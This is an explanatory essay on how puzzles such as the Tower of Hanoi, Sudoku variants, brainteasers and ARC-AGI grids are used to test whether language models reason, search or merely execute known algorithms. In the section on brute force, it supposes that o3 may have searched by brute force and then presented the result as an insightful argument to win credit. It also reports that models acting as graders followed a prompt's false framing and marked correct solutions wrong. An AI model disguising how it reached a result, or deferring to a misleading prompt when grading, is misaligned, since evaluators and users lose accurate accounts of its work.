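The same idea gives M(N), the smallest number of moves that can solve the puzzle with N disks. The largest disk cannot move until all the others are together on one other peg, which takes at least M(N − 1) moves. The largest disk then needs at least one move, and moving the others back on top of it takes at least M(N − 1) more. The program uses exactly this many, so M(N) = 2M(N − 1) + 1. Since M(1) = 1, it follows that M(N) = 2^N − 1. Eight disks need 255 moves, 10 need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. Changing the 10 in the last line of the program to 15 makes the output about 32 times as long, but the program stays the same length.

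### What Apple's researchers measured

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out long intermediate "thinking" before they answer. Models have often seen math benchmark problems in training, and the difficulty of those benchmarks is hard to adjust, so the researchers chose four puzzles that they could enlarge one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, where red and blue checkers swap ends of a row; Blocks World, where the solver rearranges stacks of blocks; and River Crossing. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

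The main models were Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without thinking, and DeepSeek's R1 and its non-reasoning counterpart, V3. Some tests also included OpenAI's o3-mini. The models had to print every move and could not run code. They made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator replayed each list of moves, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure.

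With thinking turned on, Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi (31 moves) almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy soon collapsed to about zero. R1 solved eight disks in 18.2% of attempts and collapsed at nine. In River Crossing, models mostly failed with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model's accuracy collapsed, the model began to write shorter reasoning, although it had plenty of tokens left.

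The researchers then put pseudocode for the recursive solution in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same point. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalize beyond a certain level of complexity.

### Objections to the test

The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* by Lawsen (2025), who credited Claude Opus with most of the writing. One of its objections was that the answers were too long for the models to write. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need roughly 82,000 tokens. Song, Yue and Zhang (2025) note in *Thinking Isn't an Illusion* that Apple's original tests went up to 20 disks. Solving a 20-disk puzzle takes over a million moves.

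Output limits made failure certain on the largest puzzles, but they don't explain the failures at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, made this point in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*. In a revised version of the comment, Lawsen accepts that the collapse came well before the limit and suggests the models cut their answers short anyway. One model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

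This explanation doesn't fit the errors very well. Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. If a model had just stopped early, the moves it made before stopping should have been legal.

Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. The boat held three people in the larger puzzles, and *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) explains the known result that such a boat can take at most five pairs across. The models had therefore received zeros on puzzles that have no solution. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, called Lawsen's comment an error-ridden joke and linked to an essay in which Lawsen admitted as much. The first version did contain mathematical mistakes, but the point about River Crossing was correct. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs,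 along with the Hanoi puzzles above 12 disks. They replied that their main finding still held because the models had mostly failed from three pairs upward.

A different objection concerns the word "collapse". Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, point out that small errors add up over a long list of moves. If a model gets each move right with probability p, it solves a puzzle with N disks with probability p^(2^N − 1). If p is 99.73%, the model solves seven disks 71% of the time, eight disks 50%, nine disks 25% and ten disks 6%. The model is equally reliable on every move, but on a graph these results look like a sudden loss of ability because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

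Real errors are less regular than this. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a fixed error rate fits the data poorly on long, repetitive tasks, a class in which they include the Tower of Hanoi. In their model, small errors accumulate in attention, the mechanism that picks out which earlier tokens matter, and the model prints a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. The accuracy on a task of length c is then

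P(χ²_q < q / (rc²)),

where χ²_q is the sum of the squares of q independent standard normal variables, r measures the noise per token, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong. Accuracy stays close to 1 on short tasks and then falls away. Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks, such as reversing a list, with about 200,000 prompts. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

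### Letting the model return a program

Lawsen also asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 nearly always succeeded, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but Song and colleagues got the same result in a more systematic test of two DeepSeek and two Qwen models. The table shows how often R1 succeeded in five attempts at each size.

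| How R1 had to answer | 3 disks | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print the moves | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write code and work through it in text | 5 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Write code for Python to run | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The middle row shows that writing code didn't help R1 when it also had to simulate running the code itself. The improvement came from having Python run the code, and the other three models also solved every size that way.

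Song and colleagues' results on the other puzzles are harder to trust. R1 supposedly solved River Crossing in four out of five attempts with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs, but those puzzles are impossible with the boat size Apple used, which the researchers say they kept. Either the boat was larger or the checker accepted invalid answers. No model solved Checker Jumping even with Python, which Song and colleagues take as a sign that some reasoning tasks are still beyond the models. But three checkers of each color have only 140 arrangements, so an exhaustive search would find the answer at once. A fault in the prompt or the checker seems at least as likely an explanation as a limit on the models' reasoning.

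A tool helps only if it takes over the right part of the work. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 a tool that moved one disk at a time, blocked illegal moves and reported the new position. The models no longer had to keep track of the disks, but they still had to choose every move, which the recursive program would have done for them. They failed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote out the whole list of moves, often because they got stuck in loops. These were single runs, so the exact sizes mean little.

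Marcus accepted that models could solve some of the puzzles with code. He called this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", the approach he has long advocated of combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. In his view, the results confirmed that neural networks alone are unreliable. That view is compatible with what the critics found, since they too needed Python or Lua to get correct answers for large puzzles.

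### Reruns with newer models

The collapse also appeared in the next generation of models. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine puzzles without code. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and then dropped abruptly, often by more than 50%. They had predicted that real algorithmic reasoning would decline gradually, so they take the abrupt drops as evidence of brittle pattern matching. But for the Tower of Hanoi, they give the same formula as Khan and colleagues and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. A solver that follows the right algorithm but makes rare mistakes would therefore fail their test too.

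Other results are more favorable. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro succeeds on block-stacking problems and still performs well when the researchers disguise them.

*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) repeats the comparison between text and code with OpenAI's Sol 5.6 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, using logic circuits instead of the Tower of Hanoi. Without tools, Sol solved all 10 of the shallowest circuits and Opus solved 6, but both collapsed on much deeper ones. When they could run code, both solved all 10 shallow circuits and did considerably better on the deep ones. So newer models still make mistakes in long calculations done in text, and running code still prevents most of them. None of these reruns includes the strongest models of late 2026, which may manage much longer lists.

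### Knowing, carrying out and devising

Much of the disagreement came from treating three abilities as one: knowing an algorithm, carrying it out without error, and devising it.

Asking a model to print a list of moves mainly tests whether it can carry out an algorithm. A model could also fail because it knew no method, but this is unlikely for the Tower of Hanoi, since Apple's researchers gave the models the algorithm in pseudocode and it did not help. The software engineer Sean Goedecke was puzzled that the researchers found this surprising, since the algorithm appears "over and over" in training data.

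Shojaee and colleagues reply that pseudocode didn't help with Checker Jumping either, which the models probably knew less well. But their pseudocode for that puzzle is an exhaustive search that tries every legal move and backs up from dead ends, so the models still had to find the solution themselves, in text. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better control, with prompts that contain the optimal strategy for both puzzles and require the model to write down the position after every move. Evaluators can then distinguish a badly chosen move from a mistake in updating the position.

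A program tests whether the model knows the algorithm and can write it as code, but it gives almost no evidence of whether the model can carry out the steps itself, because Python executes them.

Neither a program nor a list of moves tests whether the model could have devised the algorithm. One reason Shojaee and colleagues give for not allowing code is that standard solutions to their puzzles were probably in the training data. They are right that a correct Hanoi program is weak evidence of invention, since a model that can only remember the recursion is about as likely to write one as a model that could have discovered it. But a flawless list of 1,023 moves is also weak evidence, because the model could have produced it by carefully following the textbook method. Evaluators could change the rules, but the version that forbids direct moves between the two outer pegs, which raises the minimum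 to 3^N − 1 moves for N disks, is a textbook exercise too.

Khan and colleagues came closest to testing invention. They gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o4-mini, a Python interpreter and a River Crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four. Both models had solved puzzles with up to five pairs, usually by searching all reachable positions, but 20 pairs allow too many positions for a simple search. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a plausible rule and presented an invalid answer. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but the model tested it in Python, found the failure and switched to a "paired-couples" method.

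Keeping every actor with their own agent is an insight in the sense used here, because no position can then break the rules and no search is needed. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and after 37 crossings everyone is on the other side. Python could check this idea, but the program could not have produced it. The idea may not have been new to o4-mini, since people have been solving puzzles about couples crossing rivers for centuries. A single comparison also can't show how often the model would find it.

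### Who gets credit for delegated work

Marcus, like Shojaee and colleagues, compares a model that runs code to a student who wants to use software in an exam on integration. The teacher already knows the answers and wants to find out whether the student understands the subject. But integrating by hand often involves choosing a method, whereas printing Hanoi moves means applying one rule a thousand times. Printing the moves is more like multiplying two 100-digit numbers on paper, where a student who gets a digit wrong may still understand multiplication.

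Shojaee and colleagues also use the Chinese room, a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, to argue that someone can use tools effectively without understanding the problem. In it, a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. But he follows the rules by hand, so he resembles a model that prints moves from pseudocode at least as much as one that runs Python.

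Whether a tool can be part of the solver is an older question. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argue that thinking can take place partly outside the head. They say that a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head. Their main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook. To visit a museum, he looks up the address, while another visitor, Inga, remembers it. They hold that Otto believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They add the conditions that he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts its contents.

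Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa give the main objection in "The Bounds of Cognition" (2001). They argue that an object does not become part of a mind just because it is closely connected to one. They also say that thoughts have meaning in their own right, while the marks in a notebook mean something only because people agree on how to read them.

Suppose two people want to know how many moves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes. One works out that each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, then uses a calculator for the arithmetic. The other types the puzzle into an online solver and copies the answer.

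On Clark and Chalmers's view, the calculator can be part of the woman's thinking if she always carries it and trusts it. The man's solver can qualify in the same way, because its work would certainly count as thinking if he did it in his head, and he could keep it on his phone and trust it just as much. The man and the solver would then share credit for the solution, but the theory doesn't settle how much of it he deserves. Adams and Aizawa would leave both devices outside the mind, so the woman would get credit for finding the pattern and the man for little more than typing. Most teachers would grade them that way. Someone who accepts the extended mind can still reach the same verdict by asking which part of the larger system found the pattern.

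Adams and Aizawa's objection is hard to apply to a language model, because philosophers disagree about whether anything inside the model has meaning in its own right. An evaluator can avoid that problem by asking what the model contributed before the program ran. In the Tower of Hanoi, the model contributed more than the man, since it wrote the program, but if it remembered the recursion instead of working it out, it contributed less than the woman.

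## Insight and exhaustive search in Sudoku variants and brainteasers

The Tower of Hanoi has one standard method, and a model uses it whether it prints the moves or writes a program. Many other logic puzzles can be solved either by finding an insight that makes them easy or by having a computer try possibilities until one fits. Both approaches give the same answer, and several research groups have tried to find out which one models use.

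### Sudoku with unusual rules

A standard Sudoku is a partly filled 9×9 grid that the player must complete so that every row, column and 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. Programmers have long known how to make a computer do this. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Willison, 2006) links to a solver written in 100 lines of Python.

Hobbyists have since invented variants with extra rules, and by May 2025 the website Logic Masters Germany hosted more than 27,000 of them. Some rules are common, such as the rule that the digits along an arrow must add up to the digit in the circle at its base. Others appear in only one puzzle or series, such as one where the solver must find a rat's path through a maze of teleporters to a cupcake. Many variants start with an empty grid, so to place the first digits the solver needs a "break-in", an insight into how the rules interact.

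*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could find break-ins. It contains 100 puzzles: 15 on 4×4 grids, 15 on 6×6 and 70 on 9×9. Twenty of the 9×9 puzzles are standard Sudokus made by hand at Nikoli, the Japanese company that named the puzzle. The other fifty were picked by the hosts of *Cracking the Cryptic*, a YouTube channel where two former members of the UK's puzzle team solve variants while thinking aloud. The models could not run code, and they received each puzzle as text because models at the time often misread pictures of the grids.

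### The break-in in Ascension

*Ascension*, one of the puzzles Seely and colleagues discuss, has arrows on a 9×9 grid with no starting digits. Two cells a chess knight's move apart cannot hold the same digit. The break-in involves five circles, colored yellow, purple, green, blue and red from lower left to upper right.

The green circle is in row 4, column 6. Its digit must also appear in the 3×3 box above. Three of that box's nine cells are in column 6, which already has the digit, and two are a knight's move from the circle, where the digit can't repeat. Two more are on the circle's arrow, where each digit must be smaller because together they add up to the one in the circle. That leaves two cells, both in row 1.

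Those two cells are on the blue circle's arrow. One of them holds green's digit, and blue is the sum of the whole arrow, so blue is larger than green. The same reasoning applies to the other circles, so the digits increase in the order yellow, purple, green, blue, red.

The purple circle is the sum of two cells, one of which holds yellow's digit. Yellow is itself the sum of two cells, so purple is the sum of three digits. They are all in the same box and must be different, which makes purple at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. But green, blue and red are each larger than the circle before, so purple cannot be more than 6. Purple is 6, green is 7, blue is 8 and red is 9. (Seely and colleagues put the 6 in row 4, column 6. That is the green circle, so this looks like a slip.)

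In a video, an expert found this break-in in about four and a half minutes and finished the puzzle in about 35 minutes. None of the models made any progress. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro understood the rules but failed to narrow down the possibilities, started guessing and ended with a wrong grid.

The same model did better on *Sumthings*, a 6×6 puzzle in which the borders between regions cut blue lines into segments, and all segments of a line must have the same sum. Gemini worked out that one line had a segment of four different digits, which add up to at least 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10, and a segment of two different digits, which add up to at most 5 + 6 = 11. The line's sum was therefore 10 or 11, and so was the sum for a second line. Gemini ruled out two of the four combinations of sums because they would have repeated a digit. It then tried the other two by guessing digits until it hit a contradiction,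 and solved the puzzle. Gemini did search, but only after its own deductions had left few possibilities to try.

### What a solver would change

The table shows how many puzzles some of the models solved in May 2025, when they had to give the whole grid in one response.

| Model | 4×4 (of 15) | 6×6 (of 15) | 9×9 (of 70) | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 11 | 1 | 2 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 | 2 | 0 | 11 |
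| Qwen3 235B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Letting the models place a few digits at a time didn't help much. In that version, Gemini placed an average of 1.8 correct digits on the 9×9 puzzles before its first mistake. Seely and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked the break-in.

These scores are out of date. According to CNET's *AI Is Bad at Sudoku. It's Even Worse at Showing Its Work*, OpenAI's GPT-5 later did much better than earlier models and became the first to solve one of the modern 9×9 variants. Nobody seems to have published results for 2026 models, or for any model allowed to run code.

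Code would make a great difference. Seely and colleagues say that *Ascension* and many of the other puzzles are easy with a constraint solver, a program that takes a list of conditions and finds values that satisfy all of them. In Python, the special rules of *Ascension* take four lines:

```
for a, b in knight_pairs:
    solver.add(cell[a] != cell[b])
for circle, arrow in arrows:
    solver.add(cell[circle] == sum(cell[c] for c in arrow))
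```

The solver tries a digit, works out which digits that rules out in other cells, and backs up if any cell has none left. This is still a search, but it skips nearly all of the 9^81 ways to fill an empty grid. The programmer never has to notice that the digits in the circles increase, so a correct answer from a model with a solver would be almost no evidence of insight. Seely and colleagues left solvers out for this reason, and they suggest a separate set of puzzles for models that can use tools.

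Sakana AI (2025), the company in Japan where Seely and colleagues built the benchmark, wrote in its announcement that the hardest modern Sudokus "defy search algorithms". Seely and colleagues are more careful in the paper. They write that some puzzles have rules that are hard to turn into conditions for a solver, and they regard that translation as a meaningful test in its own right.

The rat in the maze shows why. A solver can only handle statements about variables, so a programmer has to express "the rat walks from here to the cupcake" as arithmetic. One way is to number each cell by the step on which the rat reaches it, and to require that every visited cell except the start has a neighbor that the rat reached one step earlier. Without the numbers, the solver might return a path plus a separate closed loop elsewhere in the grid. Experienced programmers know this technique, but a model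 still has to recognize that it applies to the puzzle and adapt it to teleporters. Saying only that the model "used brute force" leaves out this work, which is the most difficult part of the solution.

### Brainteasers with two kinds of solution

In *Creativity or Brute Force?* (2025), Han, Xia and colleagues tried to measure how often models search when a more elegant solution exists. They took the 250 math puzzles and 250 logic puzzles that users of the website Braingle had rated hardest. Students from a college math club removed the unclear ones, leaving 242 math puzzles and 236 logic puzzles. The students also wrote hints for the puzzles that had none.

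Seven models wrote out solutions under four prompts. The basic prompt was an instruction to reason step by step. A stricter one included a warning that brute force, guessing and unnecessary code would receive no credit. The other two were these same prompts with a hint added.

Han and colleagues contrast brute force with creative solutions, which use an insight to reduce the work. They had OpenAI's o3 label every solution, including the human ones from Braingle. Given definitions and examples, o3 answered 1 for brute force or guessing and 0 for anything else. A routine, direct calculation therefore gets the same label as a brilliant shortcut.

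The figures in the table are sums of the published figures. "Strict + hint" is the share of brute-force solutions when the prompt discouraged brute force and included a hint. The first three are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Solver | Math: correct | Brute force | Strict + hint | Logic: correct | Brute force | Strict + hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Distill Qwen 1.5B | 17% | 36% | 36% | 4% | 23% | 27% |
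| R1 Distill Qwen 14B | 41% | 38% | 38% | 22% | 38% | 37% |
| R1 Distill Llama 70B | 42% | 34% | 32% | 24% | 30% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 58% | 41% | 36% | 38% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 67% | 20% | 14% | 45% | 17% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 24% | 17% | 49% | 21% | 18% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% | 13% | 7% | 68% | 18% | 6% |
| Human solutions | | 13% | | | 10% | |

On the math puzzles, o3 used exhaustive search about as often as the people whose solutions appear on Braingle, though mostly on different puzzles. The comparison makes o3 look slightly better than it should, because the percentages exclude some of the hardest problems, to which o3 gave no response.

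Han and colleagues conclude that models rely less on brute force as they become larger and more capable. Their data support this better for capability than for size. Among the three smaller models, going from 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters barely changed the use of brute force on math problems and increased it on logic problems. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the same size, yet V3 used brute force about twice as often. The main difference is that R1 is a reasoning model.

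The effect of the prompts also depended on the model. The strict prompt alone cut o3's search rate on math from 13% to 6%, but it led V3 and the smallest model to search slightly more often on the logic puzzles. Hints alone reduced searching on math for four models and slightly increased it for three. Combining the strict prompt with hints worked best for the stronger models.

### Sandy and Sue

One of the math puzzles can be solved by insight or by exhaustive search. Sandy and Sue each have a whole number of dollars, at most a million. If Sue gave Sandy a certain sum, they would have equal amounts. If Sandy gave Sue the same sum instead, Sue would have twice as much as Sandy. Moving the first digit of Sue's amount to the end gives Sandy's amount. How much does each have?

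Call Sandy's amount S, Sue's amount U and the sum x. The two gifts give

S + x = U − x and U + x = 2(S − x).

Eliminating x leaves 5U = 7S. So for some whole number k, Sandy has 5k dollars and Sue has 7k. In its answer to the basic prompt, o3 got this far and then reported that "a direct check" gave the solution. A program can do such a check in four lines:

```
for k in range(1, 142858):
    sue = str(7 * k)
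    if int(sue[1:] + sue[0]) == 5 * k:
        print(5 * k, 7 * k)
```

It prints 384615 and 538461 almost immediately.

When the prompt discouraged brute force, o3 wrote the digit move as algebra. Suppose Sue's amount has n digits, of which the first is d, and the remaining digits form the number R. Then U = d × 10^(n−1) + R, and moving the first digit to the end gives S = 10R + d. Putting both into 5U = 7S gives

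65R = d × (5 × 10^(n−1) − 7).

o3 then observed that the right-hand side must be divisible by 65 and wrote down d = 5 and n = 6 without giving a reason, though both values can be derived. The left side is a multiple of 5 and the bracket never is, so d must be 5. Dividing both sides by 5 gives 13R = 5 × 10^(n−1) − 7, and among lengths up to six digits, only n = 6 makes the right side a multiple of 13. Then R = 499,993 / 13 = 38,461, so Sue has $538,461 and Sandy has $384,615.

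Han and colleagues present the two answers as brute force and insight, but both contain some of each. Without any reasoning, a program would have to try a trillion pairs of amounts. The ratio of 7 to 5 cuts this to 142,857 candidates. The algebra leaves nine possible first digits and six possible lengths, or 54 combinations, and noticing that the first digit, d, must be 5 leaves six. Since o3 skipped the reasoning for its last step, it may well have tried some of the 54 combinations. The label changes from brute force to insight somewhere between 142,857 candidates and 54, a difference that matters much more when working by hand than when running a program.

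### Whether searching shows a lack of insight

Han and colleagues call guess-and-check a less sophisticated form of reasoning and treat a model's reliance on it as a limitation. But a solver may search because it can't think of a better method, or because searching is the quickest one. If o3 had searched because it couldn't find another solution, forbidding brute force should have lowered its score. It solved 79.6% of the math puzzles with both the basic prompt and the strict one, which forbade brute force, although its rate of brute force halved under the strict prompt. Its score on the logic puzzles rose slightly. This suggests that o3 could apparently do without much of its searching.

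Alternatively, o3 could have searched by brute force and then written up the result as an argument, because it had read that brute force would get no credit. The grader would not have seen the search, since it saw only the solution that o3 wrote for the reader and not the long reasoning that came before. The unexplained d = 5 and n = 6 would fit this explanation.

Han and colleagues also looked for signs that models search when the elegant solution is beyond them. They asked each model to summarize the human solution to a puzzle, and found that models searched more often on puzzles they summarized badly, though the pattern was uneven. On math puzzles with a hint, R1 searched in 37% of those it summarized badly and 19% of those it summarized well, but with the basic prompt the rate was 20% for both. With the basic prompt, o3 searched slightly more often on puzzles it summarized well. A puzzle's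 difficulty could also cause both the poor summary and the search.

Searching is the right choice for some of the puzzles. In one, four students with four different grades each make conditional statements such as "If I get an A, then Lucy will get a D." There are only 24 ways to assign the grades, so checking them all is fast, and it proves that the answer is unique. Another puzzle asks for the only whole number that is not a palindrome but whose cube is. DeepSeek's V3 checked some small numbers by hand, gave up too early and answered 26, although it had just worked out that 26³ is 17,576. A loop that tries numbers in order soon reaches 2201, whose cube is 10,662,526,601.

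Solving a puzzle without search doesn't show that a model had an insight either, because it may have remembered the solution. One of the math puzzles asks for the smallest number that is the sum of two cubes in two different ways. Mathematicians know the answer, 1729, from a story about a taxi, and a model that remembered it would score 0 for brute force. All the puzzles and their solutions come from a public website. Han and colleagues argue that contamination is limited because the models still fail many puzzles. Those failures show that the models haven't memorized every solution, but they could still have memorized the elegant ones they gave.

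### Writing the search program

The argument that search is the easy option holds only if a model can write a working search program. *PUZZLEPLEX* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared models that played puzzles themselves with models that wrote a program to play for them. The benchmark has 15 kinds of puzzle, many from a column in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The puzzles are for one or two players, and some involve chance. In the instruction-based version, the model receives the state of the puzzle and gives its moves in text. In the code-based version, the researchers sampled 32 programs from the model for each puzzle and ran them all.

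Long and colleagues left puzzles of chance out of the instruction-based version, so a fair comparison has to leave them out too. On the easy one-player puzzles without chance, where scores run from 0 to 1, R1 scored 0.64 when it made the moves itself and an average of 0.33 when it wrote programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 0.44 to 0.34. Three weaker models did slightly better with programs. The margins of error are very wide, sometimes wider than the whole scale, so the exact order of the models is unreliable.

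Writing code helped with the Tower of Hanoi because the models already knew the recursion. Here a model had to devise a strategy for an unfamiliar puzzle and write it as a program in the benchmark's format. Only 54% of the runs with R1's programs ended normally, compared with 79% of the games R1 played itself. Most of the failures came from syntax errors, crashes or programs that did not meet the requirements. Only about 1% ran out of time, so slow searches were rarely the cause.

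The researchers' own programs, which use textbook methods such as exhaustive search and dynamic programming, scored 0.89 on the same puzzles. Known techniques were therefore enough to do well, but the models often failed to apply them. Gemini's best programs out of 32 averaged 0.68, well above its usual program and above its score when it played the puzzles directly. However, picking the best of many programs is itself a strategy, and here the researchers picked them. An agent that could run its code and fix the errors would probably have avoided many of the models' failures.

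### Checking every move

A benchmark can also check the steps of a solution. For *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, Waugh (2026) collected 62,231 logic puzzles of 94 kinds from puzz.link, a Japanese puzzle community, and tested 51 models on 300 of them. After any move, a program can report which rule the board breaks and where, for example that two shaded cells are adjacent. According to Waugh, the solutions are unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, because community members share puzzles freely but consider it bad manners to post solutions.

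In one version of the test, models gave all their moves at once. In the other, they could make moves, have the program check the board, and start again. On the 84 puzzles it attempted both ways, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 20.2% without this feedback and 56.0% with it. Feedback raised Claude Opus 4.6's score without extended thinking from almost zero to 30% on a set of 30 puzzles, but its score with extended thinking rose only from 28.6% to 33.3%. These figures are rough because Waugh ran each test once and many requests to GPT-5.2 failed before it gave any answer.

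Waugh sees reasoning and checking as two separate ways to improve. Checking also makes trial and error much easier, because the model can make a guess, find that it breaks a rule and try something else. This is how a constraint solver works, except that the model chooses the guesses. The typical attempt took 29 turns, and the longest took 1,221 turns and more than 14 hours. Some of the gain may therefore have come from search and some from better reasoning, and the scores don't show how much came from each.

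The checker also cannot show whether the model used insight or search, because it tests only whether a move breaks a rule. A lucky guess passes the same test as a careful deduction, and a wrong move can pass too if the contradiction appears only later. The records do include the model's guesses and corrections. A model that deduced each move would rarely have to take one back, so an evaluator could count reversals as evidence of guessing. This would work only if the model guessed on the board rather than in its private reasoning.

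If models could use solvers, a correct answer to a puzzle in Waugh's dataset would be little evidence of creativity, because a solver had already found the unique solution to every one of the 62,231 puzzles.

### Problems that are too large to search

Evaluators can also avoid judging the path by choosing problems where plain search fails. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues did this in *MathConstruct* (2025), a benchmark of more than 100 competition problems that ask for a mathematical object with specified properties. A program checks the object, so any valid one counts. The best models at the time solved a little over half of the problems. The researchers can create new versions of a problem by changing its numbers, and larger numbers make exhaustive search impractical even for a model that can run code.

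For example, in one classic puzzle the solver must arrange the numbers from 1 to 100 in a row so that the average of any two numbers never appears between them. With only the numbers 1 to 4, a program can try all 24 orders and find 1, 3, 2, 4. With 100 numbers, there are about 10^158 orders, which is too many to try.

The insight is that the average of an odd and an even number is not a whole number. If all the odd numbers go on the left and all the even ones on the right, only pairs within the same half can have their average between them. A valid order for half as many numbers gives the even half when each number is doubled, and the odd half when 1 is then subtracted from each. This turns 1, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 5, 3, 7, 2, 6, 4, 8, and the same step works for any size. A program based on this idea is only a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can see the insight in it.

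A correct answer for 100 numbers is thus good evidence that the model did not try every order. It is weaker evidence against a cleverer search that drops unpromising partial orders early, so designers of such a problem should test it with good solvers first. Making the problem larger makes search harder, but a model could still recall the odd-even trick, which is well known among people who train for competitions.

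### Grading the path

Grading a solver's steps can reveal differences that don't show in the answer. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the solver has to find a six-digit number from several clues. The longest clue gives the sum of the number and five rearrangements of its digits. Across the six numbers, each digit appears once in every position, so the sum is always 111,111 times the sum of the digits. The human solution starts from this fact, which quickly narrows the candidates to a few. The model o3 checked this clue last, writing out all six numbers for its candidate, 416723, and adding them up. An evaluator who saw only "416723" could not tell that o3 had missed the shortcut.

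Han and colleagues mostly relied on o3 for grading, although it was also one of the models under test. They checked 20 of o3's correctness judgments for each model and found no mistakes, but they don't report a similar check of its brute-force labels.

Their other results suggest that such labels depend heavily on the grader. They had o3 and R1 divide the human solutions to the hardest math puzzles into steps and mark each step as creative or routine. Both graders counted an average of 7.8 steps per solution, but o3 marked 2.1 of them as creative and R1 marked 3.9. In one case, R1 marked the final statement of the answer as creative. In V3's failed attempt at the palindrome puzzle, the only step o3 marked as creative was the one where V3 stopped checking numbers and guessed 26.

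Models are also easily misled by their prompts. In another experiment, Han and colleagues gave each of six models a correct human solution, presented as the model's own mistaken work, and a flawed solution, presented as the right one. In most cases the models labeled the correct solution wrong, as the prompt implied. A model that grades this way might also accept a confident write-up that hides the fact that the solution was found by search.

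Human graders with a shared set of examples would help, but they would still rely on the model's account of what it did. When a model solves a puzzle by running code, the program is better evidence. In the puzzle about Sandy and Sue, an evaluator can see from the loop whether the model left the computer a trillion, 142,857, or six candidates to check.

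## Grid puzzles solved by generating and testing many programs

In an ARC-AGI puzzle, the solver sees a few finished grids and has to work out the rule, whereas in a Sudoku variant the rules are given and the solver looks for a grid that satisfies them. Researchers have approached ARC-AGI puzzles by having a model write thousands of candidate rules as Python programs, while a computer discards the ones that don't fit those grids.

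### Inferring a rule from examples

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. A harder set in the same format, ARC-AGI-2, followed in 2025. As Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) explain in *ARC Prize 2025*, each puzzle has a few examples, typically three, of an input grid paired with an output grid. Grids have up to 30 rows, 30 columns and ten colors. The solver has to find the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to a new input, with two attempts to get the output grid exactly right. Every puzzle has its own rule, but the rules use only concepts that children learn very early, such as objects and counting.

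Here is a small puzzle of this kind, with digits for the colors and 0 for black:

```
Example 1            Example 2            Test
2 0 0     0 0 0      0 4 0     0 0 0      0 7 0     ? ? ?
0 0 3  →  0 0 0      1 0 0  →  0 4 0      5 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     2 0 3      0 6 0     1 6 0      0 2 8     ? ? ?
```

Most people would see colored squares falling to the bottom of the grid. This Python function does the same:

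```
def transform(grid):
    columns = []
    for column in zip(*grid):
        colored = [c for c in column if c != 0]
        columns.append([0] * (len(column) - len(colored)) + colored)
    return [list(row) for row in zip(*columns)]
```

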